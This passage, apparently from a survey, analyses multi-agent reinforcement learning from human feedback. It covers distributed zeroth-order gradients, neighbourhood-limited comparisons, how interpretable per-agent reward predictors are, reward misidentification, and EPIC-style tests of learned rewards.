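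### Comparing one neighbourhood at a time

A designer can also limit what each judge has to watch. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers agents in a network, such as the controllers of neighbouring traffic lights. Each comparison for an agent covers $H$ steps and includes only the agents within $\kappa$ links of it. In a chain with $\kappa = 1$, the judge sees at most three agents, however long the chain is.

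The method trains no reward predictor. It makes small random changes to the policies and uses comparisons to find out which changes helped:

1. Each agent $i$ draws a random vector $v_i$ and adds $\mu v_i$ to its policy's parameters, where $\mu$ is a small number.
2. The team runs the old and the changed policies $K$ times each. For every agent and every pair of runs, $M$ judges compare the two recordings of that agent's neighbourhood.
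3. The share of judges who prefer the changed run, $\hat p_i^k$, gives an estimate of the difference in total reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this estimate is the log-odds of $\hat p_i^k$.
4. Each agent moves its parameters in proportion to

$$\hat g_i = \frac{1}{K\mu} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\frac{\hat p_i^k}{1-\hat p_i^k}\; v_i.$$

If 73% of the judges prefer the changed run in every pair, the log-odds are 1. With $\mu = 0.1$, a parameter whose random number was 0.5 has an estimated gradient of 5, so the update moves it further in the direction of the change. An agent's neighbours change their policies at the same time, so the agent also gets credit for their improvements. The agents draw their vectors independently, so the resulting errors in credit average out over many updates.

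With four agents, $M = 1{,}000$ and $K = 500$, Dai and colleagues' method used 2 million judgements for each update of the team's policies. With twenty agents and smaller values of $M$ and $K$, each update took 400,000. By comparison, AMADPO needs 5,000 agent labels for 500 pairs of segments with ten agents. The rates in Dai and colleagues' convergence result imply that halving the target for the average squared gradient takes at least 32 times as many judgements.

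Dai and colleagues suggest that a pre-trained preference model could replace the judges. Someone would still have to train that model on comparisons and choose between local and centralised inputs for it.

Small neighbourhoods also don't guarantee fast learning in large teams. One term in the convergence bound is proportional to $N d^2 / T$, where $N$ is the number of agents, $d$ the number of policy parameters in the whole team and $T$ the number of updates. If every agent has the same number of parameters, going from four agents to twenty multiplies this term by 125 for the same $T$. The bound may be loose, but it doesn't show that the number of updates can stay the same as the team grows.

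The preference model also divides a neighbourhood's reward by the size of the whole team, to match the team's objective. If the reward for the agents on screen is higher by 2 in one of two recordings, a judge under this model prefers that recording 62% of the time in a team of four, but only 52% of the time in a team of twenty. This is odd, since real judges would have no reason to become less consistent because of agents they can't see.

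### How quickly influence fades with distance

Leaving out distant agents is safe only if they have little effect. In Dai and colleagues' model, an agent's reward depends on its own state and action, and its next state depends on its own action and its neighbours' current states. Influence therefore travels one link per step. An agent $\kappa + 1$ links away can't affect agent $i$'s reward for the first $\kappa + 1$ steps, and by then the discount has reduced the effect. If rewards lie between 0 and $\bar r$, the total effect on agent $i$'s expected reward is at most

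$$\gamma^{\kappa+1}\bar r + \gamma^{\kappa+2}\bar r + \dots = \frac{\gamma^{\kappa+1}\,\bar r}{1-\gamma}.$$

*Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (2019) calls this exponential decay. Dai and colleagues build on its results and don't have to assume separately that influence fades, because the decay follows from local interactions, local policies, bounded rewards and discounting. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) adds that influence can fade faster than the discount in some systems. There is no discount when agents maximise their long-run average reward, but *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) shows that influence still decays in a large class of such problems, though not in all.

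The argument concerns later consequences, so it doesn't justify leaving out an agent that affects the immediate reward, such as a robot in another robot's path.

For each agent, Dai and colleagues bound the error in the gradient that comes from limiting the comparisons to $H$ steps and $\kappa$ links:

$$\text{error} \le \frac{BR}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[(H+1)\gamma^H + 2\gamma^{\kappa+1}\right].$$

$R$ is the largest possible size of a reward, and $B$ limits how strongly the log-probability of an action responds to the policy's parameters. The error falls exponentially in both $H$ and $\kappa$, but slowly if $\gamma$ is close to 1. In the four-agent experiment, $\gamma = 0.9$, $H = 20$ and $\kappa = 1$, so the bracket is 4.2. The gradient can't exceed $BR/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the bound allows an error about four times as large as the largest possible gradient. Even 50 steps and nine links would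 only reduce the bracket to 0.96. With $\gamma = 0.5$, ten steps and five links would reduce it to 0.04.

The method worked much better than this guarantee suggests. Four agents on a $5 \times 5$ grid had to reach a common goal, and their average return came close to the best possible. It was higher than that of DPO, a centralised preference method, and that of an actor-critic algorithm that received the true rewards. In this task, neighbours affect an agent only by changing how often it slips, which falls from 10% of moves to 2% as they reach the goal, so ignoring distant agents has little effect. The agents can finish in four steps, which explains why horizons of 5, 10 and 20 steps gave similar results. Adding pairs of runs helped more than adding judges.

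In the second task, twenty predators hunt ten prey on an $8 \times 8$ grid. The method again beat both alternatives, and larger values of $\kappa$ improved the result. But the task doesn't fit the model, because predators that catch the same prey split the reward, while the network links predators in a chain by number rather than position. Predators 1 and 18, for example, start on the same square but are 17 links apart. Some of the benefit of a larger $\kappa$ may therefore come from showing the judge interactions that the model leaves out.

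A reward predictor could use the same neighbourhoods as its input. In a chain with $\kappa = 1$, the table for one neighbourhood has at most 125,000 entries, however large the team is. On a square grid, where each agent has up to four neighbours, a neighbourhood grows from 5 agents at $\kappa = 1$ to 13 at $\kappa = 2$, so its size depends on the shape of the network as well as the number of links.

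### The landmark task with more agents

Zhang and colleagues tested their summed predictor on the landmark task with four to seven agents. They kept all settings at their defaults and trained with five random seeds. The returns are per agent:

| Agents | Trained on data with some weaker members | Trained on experts only | Random actions | Advantage of the better trained team over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
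| 4 | −31.1 | −31.7 | −50.8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | −28.3 | −28.8 | −36.9 | 8.7 |
| 6 | −26.9 | −27.2 | −28.6 | 1.6 |
| 7 | −25.5 | −26.3 | −23.6 | −1.9 |

The trained teams' returns rise with the number of agents, but random teams' returns rise much faster, so the scale of the task evidently changes. Relative to random teams, the trained teams do steadily worse as agents are added, and with seven agents their returns are lower. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their approach handles more agents without introducing new problems, and attribute the difficulties to multi-agent learning in general.

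The experiment can't confirm that explanation. It has no policies trained on the true reward, which would show whether the reward predictor was the problem. The table omits the returns of the experts who produced the recordings. If those experts performed poorly with seven agents, policies that stay close to their behaviour would too. Collisions are another possible cause, because seven agents form 21 pairs that could collide, while four agents form only 6. All the predictors were of the same type, so the results don't show whether a centralised one would have worked better.

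For each particle task in their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues recorded 38,400 episodes of 26 steps and generated labels for 384,000 pairs. At 20 seconds per pair, a person would already need more than 2,100 hours to label them all once.

### Can people compare recordings of many agents?

None of the studies discussed here measures how accurately people compare recordings as the number of agents grows. The closest evidence comes from research on robot swarms, large groups of simple robots that follow local rules.

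In *From One to Many*, Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues (2024) asked 18 people to keep small robots inside an arena of 2.2 by 1.6 metres. The arena always held 15 robots, but the number that moved varied from 1 to 15. Participants had a single button that made all the moving robots turn. They found the task harder when more robots moved, although neighbouring conditions, such as 13 and 15, didn't differ significantly. They reported being more absorbed with five or more moving robots than with one. The study measured how difficult the task felt, not how well people judged, and steering live robots differs from comparing two recordings that a judge can replay.

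People can form an impression of a group without following each member. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) varied how fast robots moved, how far apart they stayed and how long they broadcast signals, and participants consistently perceived some of the behaviours as warm and competent. Annotators who label a whole team rely on a similar overall impression, but they can form consistent impressions and still misjudge how well the team did its job.

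Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, make a recording of a robot swarm easier to judge by compressing it into one picture of all the robots' paths over the final steps. A person assigns the picture to a known type of group behaviour or declares it a new type. Because all the robots in a swarm run the same controller, the person doesn't have to single out any of them, so the time this takes need not grow with the number of robots.

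This kind of picture suits questions about the shape of a group's movement but is less suitable for interactions that depend on timing, because two crossing paths look the same whether the robots collided or passed the spot several seconds apart.

With agent labels, a judge does not have to form an overall impression of the team, but labelling takes longer as the team grows. If the judge watches two ten-second clips once for each agent, a team of fifty takes nearly 17 minutes per pair of segments, compared with 20 seconds for a team label. For 500 pairs, that is about 139 hours, compared with about 3.

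Team labels become less informative about each agent as the team grows, however, because they more often favour the segment in which that agent played worse. In the earlier example, each agent plays well half the time. Suppose a designer takes only the comparisons where a given agent plays well in just one segment, and counts how often the team label favours that segment. For the count to be two standard errors above chance, the designer needs about 10 such comparisons in a team of five, 23 in a team of ten and 120 in a team of fifty. The number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to team size, but each one provides evidence about many agents at once. Fitting all the agents' contributions together can reduce the number further, provided that their behaviour varies independently and the judge can still tell which team did better.

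## What a predictor's outputs reveal about each agent

After a failed delivery, a designer may look at the reward predictor's outputs to find out which robot was at fault. If robot 1 scored 0.9 and robot 2 scored 0.1, robot 2 looks like the culprit. Whether the numbers support that conclusion depends on what makes a score interpretable, and people use the word for three different properties:

- A score is readable if it is a single number that belongs to one agent.
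- It is accurate if it matches what the agent contributed to the team reward, relative to some default action.
- It is explanatory if it reflects the judge's reasons for preferring a segment.

A score can't be both accurate and explanatory if the judge missed something. In the earlier example of a camera that shows only the loading bay, an accurate score penalises a robot for a collision in the storeroom, but a score that explains the judge's choice ignores the collision because the judge never saw it.

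A local predictor's scores are easy to trace because each depends only on one agent's own observations and actions, but this also makes them inaccurate when agents interact. In the lever game with right as the default, playing left contributes 1 if the teammate also plays left and −1 otherwise. A local predictor gives the same score in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 1 in one of them. Its scores can't explain the judge's choices either, because the judge's preference between agent 2's levers depends on which lever agent 1 plays.

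Agent labels can make scores explanatory. Mu and colleagues argue that, with unlimited labels covering every relevant state and joint action, each agent's learned reward converges to its teacher's criterion, up to a change of scale and a constant. Whether the scores are also accurate depends on the teacher. In one of their tasks, a stationary speaker names a landmark and a listener has to go there. The scripted teachers judge the speaker by whether it names the right landmark, and the listener by how precisely it reaches the one named. If the speaker names the wrong landmark and the listener goes straight to it, the teachers blame only the speaker. A difference reward could penalise the listener as well, because the team would have done better if the listener had gone elsewhere, even though the listener could not have known that.

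### How closely learned rewards match known ones

Zhang and colleagues compare predicted rewards with the true rewards of their simulators, after rescaling both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If two such series have a correlation of $\rho$, their mean squared difference is $2(1-\rho)$. The errors in the paper therefore imply roughly these correlations:

| Recordings | Spread | Tag | Reference | Overcooked |
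|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, teams with one weaker member, rookies and random teams | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.41 | −0.02 |
| Experts, teams with one weaker member and random teams | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Experts and random teams | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Experts only | 0.66 | 0.26 | −0.17 | 0.14 |

The predicted rewards match the true rewards well in Spread, the landmark task, but poorly in Tag, where predators chase a prey. In the plotted recording from Reference, the predictions follow the true reward considerably more closely than a correlation of 0.41 would suggest. With expert recordings alone, the predictions for Reference contained almost no useful signal.

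In Overcooked, the correlation between predicted and true rewards is close to zero for the dataset that produced the best policies and highest for the one that produced the worst. Zhang and colleagues explain that a predictor can reward cooking a dish when the true reward is for serving it. Each happens once per dish, so the returns are almost the same, but the rewards come at different times. If each event happens once every 20 steps and the two never coincide, the correlation is −0.05 and the squared difference is 2.1, about what the paper reports.

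A correlation near zero could mean that the predictor learned nothing or that it gives the right rewards too early. Adding up the rewards over longer stretches, such as 40 steps, before comparing them could distinguish the two, because early rewards would then match much better and random outputs would not. The high return in Overcooked doesn't show which explanation is correct, because the penalty for leaving the recorded behaviour may have produced most of it.

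The evidence on MAPT, the transformer that reads all agents' data, is contradictory. Zhu and colleagues say that its reconstructed reward "closely resembles" the reward experts defined. Kou and colleagues plot its predictions against the true team reward on MMM2, a StarCraft map with ten units on the learning side, and conclude that it fails to reconstruct the reward. They give no correlation, but the predictions in their plot don't track the true values. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the axis for the predictions runs from about −2 to 6, though a difference in range is not itself an error in a learned reward.

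Even so, MAPT's rewards were of some use on this map. With the lower-quality recordings, policies trained on MAPT's rewards had a return of 6.1, compared with 6.4 for the true reward and 2.7 for imitation. With the better recordings, the returns were 5.8 for MAPT, 9.1 for the true reward and 3.2 for imitation. A reward can evidently favour better play even if it matches the true reward poorly step by step.

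### Whether better agents get higher scores

These comparisons all measure how closely the predictions match a reward, but a close match for the team would not show that each agent's share is right. Kou and colleagues come closer to testing the shares. They trained four types of predictor on team and agent labels, then checked which agents received high weights in new recordings from two difficult maps. They compared the weights with the known skill level of the policy that controlled each unit. In a team of $N$, units controlled by a medium policy should get weights above $1/N$, and those controlled by a poor policy should get weights below it.

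The plain network and the recurrent network (LSTM) failed, even with agent labels, because they gave many poor units weights above $1/N$. The Preference Transformer did reasonably well and MAPT did better. Kou and colleagues show the weight distributions but don't report how often each predictor was wrong.

The test also depends on comparisons that the labels do not determine. The weights depend on how different agents score in the same segment, but each agent label compares one agent across two segments, so a constant can be added to all of an agent's scores without changing the labels' predicted probabilities. On MMM2, for example, the team includes a Medivac, which heals, and Marines, which shoot. Suppose a predictor correctly gives a good Medivac 1 and a poor Marine 0. Adding 2 to every Marine's score leaves the predicted probabilities for the agent labels unchanged, and those for the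 team labels too if the predictor averages over agents. But the poor Marine now scores 2 and gets 2.7 times the Medivac's weight. The two failures may therefore come partly from the labels, although the transformers did better with the same labels. Comparing only units of the same type would be fairer.

Success on this test would show that the predictor can identify skilled policies, but not that it can measure what those policies contributed in a particular battle.

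### Recognising experts by their habits

Zhang and colleagues warn that a predictor can learn to reward experts' habits. Suppose every expert team opens with the same message and no other team sends it. A predictor that gives each agent 1 for sending the message and 0 for everything else will always rank expert teams above the others. Its outputs are easy to read, but agents trained on them would repeat the message and might never do the task.

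*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats such errors as a form of causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that merely accompanies the real cause. Its example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so agents can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin.

A predictor can rank held-out comparisons accurately and still reward the wrong behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a predictor for a single robot arm on more than 52,000 comparisons. It ranked 96.6% of test pairs correctly, but policies trained on it reached the target 10% of the time, compared with 83% for policies trained on the true reward. The arm learned to spin very fast instead. The predictor gave the spinning policy an average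 return of 45 and the successful one 3.4, which shows that the failure came from the predictor and not from policy training. A designer who can train policies on the true reward can run the same check for a team.

Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant inputs, such as the angles of the arm's joints, greatly improved the results. This favours local predictors, since a predictor that reads ten agents' data has many more irrelevant features it could rely on by mistake. But they also found that hiding relevant features can make the problem worse, which counts against local predictors when teammates' data is relevant.

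Zhang and colleagues suggest using more varied recordings, training experts to avoid irrelevant patterns, or applying their penalty on sudden changes in reward. The penalty can discourage a predictor from putting all the reward on one opening message, but it would do little about a habit that lasts for the whole recording, such as a formation that only experts keep.

### Rewards that pile up at one moment

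A label for a whole recording constrains only the total reward, so the predictor may put most of the reward on one step. In Zhang and colleagues' plots, predictors trained without the smoothing penalty produce such spikes. Spiky and smooth rewards fit the labels about equally well. In Spread, the prediction loss was 0.350 without the penalty and 0.361 with the standard penalty.

The choice affected the policies more. Removing the penalty lowered the return from −20.8 to −22.2 in Spread and from −18.9 to −21.9 in Reference. It made almost no difference in Overcooked and raised the return slightly in Tag, where the true reward itself spikes when a predator catches the prey.

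When agents act at different times, a predictor that places reward at the wrong time can also credit the wrong agent. Suppose agent 1 cooks every dish and agent 2 serves them all. A predictor that gives a reward of 1 for each dish cooked and another that gives 1 for each dish served will assign the same total to every complete recording. But the first makes agent 1 look responsible for everything, while the second makes agent 2 look responsible.

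Shorter clips can help show whether the reward is for cooking or for serving. For example, a judge could compare a clip that ends after the cooking but before the serving with one in which nothing happens. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that the judge prefers the cooking clip 73% of the time if the reward is for cooking, and 50% of the time if it is for serving. But even if the reward is for serving, a person might prefer the cooking clip because they expect someone to serve the dish. Their answer would then show what they value at that moment, and not necessarily when the task gives the reward.

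### Attention weights and credit

MAPT's attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so they look like credit scores. This reading has some basis, because the weight on a time step multiplies that step's reward in the segment's total and so affects the prediction. Weights between agents control how much information passes from one agent's token to another's. If a teammate's weight is close to zero in every layer, that teammate probably had little influence on the result.

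A large attention weight is weak evidence that an agent contributed a lot, because attention multiplies each agent's weight by a value computed from that agent's token. If agent 1 has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, and agent 2 has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 2, agent 2 adds 0.2 to the weighted sum and agent 1 adds only 0.09. An agent may also get a large weight because it is doing damage and the network needs information from its token to detect that damage.

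Interactions between agents make it even harder to interpret the weights as credit. In the earlier lever example, both agents have an attention weight of 0.5 whether or not the levers match, but agent 1's difference reward for playing left is 1 when they match and −1 when they don't. In later layers, an agent's token also contains information about its teammates, so a weight on that token no longer refers to that agent alone.

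The weights that Kou and colleagues tested are different because AMADPO computes them from the agents' scores, so an agent with a higher weight than a teammate always has a higher score. But the weights add up to 1, so five equally good agents would each get 0.2, as would five equally bad ones.

Attention weights are best used to choose which agents to investigate. Finding out whether an agent affected the prediction requires changing its behaviour and running the predictor again.

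### Three tests with known answers

One test is to replace a teammate's behaviour and see whether an agent's score changes when it should. In the narrow passage, each robot that enters earns 1 for the team and a collision costs 5. Here are the value of agent 1's entry relative to waiting, and the best additive fit when all joint actions are equally common:

| Teammate | True contribution of entering | Local predictor |
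|---|---|---|
| waits | 1 | −1.5 |
| enters | −4 | −1.5 |

The local predictor fails because its score doesn't change when the relevant teammate's behaviour does. The test should also include a teammate whose behaviour is irrelevant, such as a robot cleaning another room. A centralised predictor fails if changing that robot's behaviour changes agent 1's score, whereas a local predictor passes automatically if agent 1 can't see the robot. Rerunning the simulator from the same state is safer than editing the recording, because a change in one robot's behaviour soon changes what the others observe.

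A designer can also replace one agent's action. Suppose the predicted return of a recording falls from 2.0 to 1.2 when the designer removes the agent's opening message. If the true return stays the same when the simulator reruns the episode without the message, the predictor has learned to reward a habit that doesn't help the agents. In Reference, where agents must tell each other their targets, the true return might fall too, and the message would deserve credit.

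The remaining test compares the learned reward with a known one. A direct comparison is too strict, because rewards can differ at every step and still lead to the same behaviour. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, the reward

$$r'(s,\mathbf{a},s') = r(s,\mathbf{a},s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

has the same optimal policies as $r$. This is the potential-based form that appeared earlier, in the rewards derived from language-model rankings. Suppose an agent carries a meal from the kitchen through a hallway to a counter and then delivers it, which ends the episode. With $\gamma = 1$, let $\Phi$ be 0 in the kitchen, 1/3 in the hallway, 2/3 at the counter and 0 after delivery:

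| Move | Known reward | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to hallway | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Hallway to counter | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Counter to delivery | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Hallway back to kitchen | 0 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Wait in hallway | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Subtracting $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ from predictor A's output gives exactly the known reward. Predictor B still gives a reward of 1/3 for waiting, and no choice of $\Phi$ removes this, because waiting leaves the state unchanged. Agents trained on B could get more reward by never delivering the meal.

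*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) turns this idea into a general measure called EPIC. EPIC converts both rewards to a standard form that is the same for every $\Phi$, then computes their correlation $\rho$ and a distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is also unaffected by differences in scale and by any constant added to every step. The constant is harmless if all episodes have the same length, but if the agents can end an episode early, a positive constant rewards them for delaying.

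EPIC has other limits. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that it evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where the outputs can be inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses comparisons where the sample covers few of the possible transitions, which is likely when there are many agents. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of this type is sound, so a small distance doesn't guarantee that policies trained on the learned reward will do well under the true one.

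Passing this test doesn't show that a predictor scores each agent correctly. If one agent carries the meal to the counter and another delivers it, predictor A gives the carrier 2/3 of the credit and the known reward gives it none, yet the two are equivalent for training the team. Comparing team totals also can't detect reward that the predictor has shifted from one agent to another. To check the individual scores, a designer needs a known reward for each agent, or difference rewards calculated from the true team reward with a stated default.
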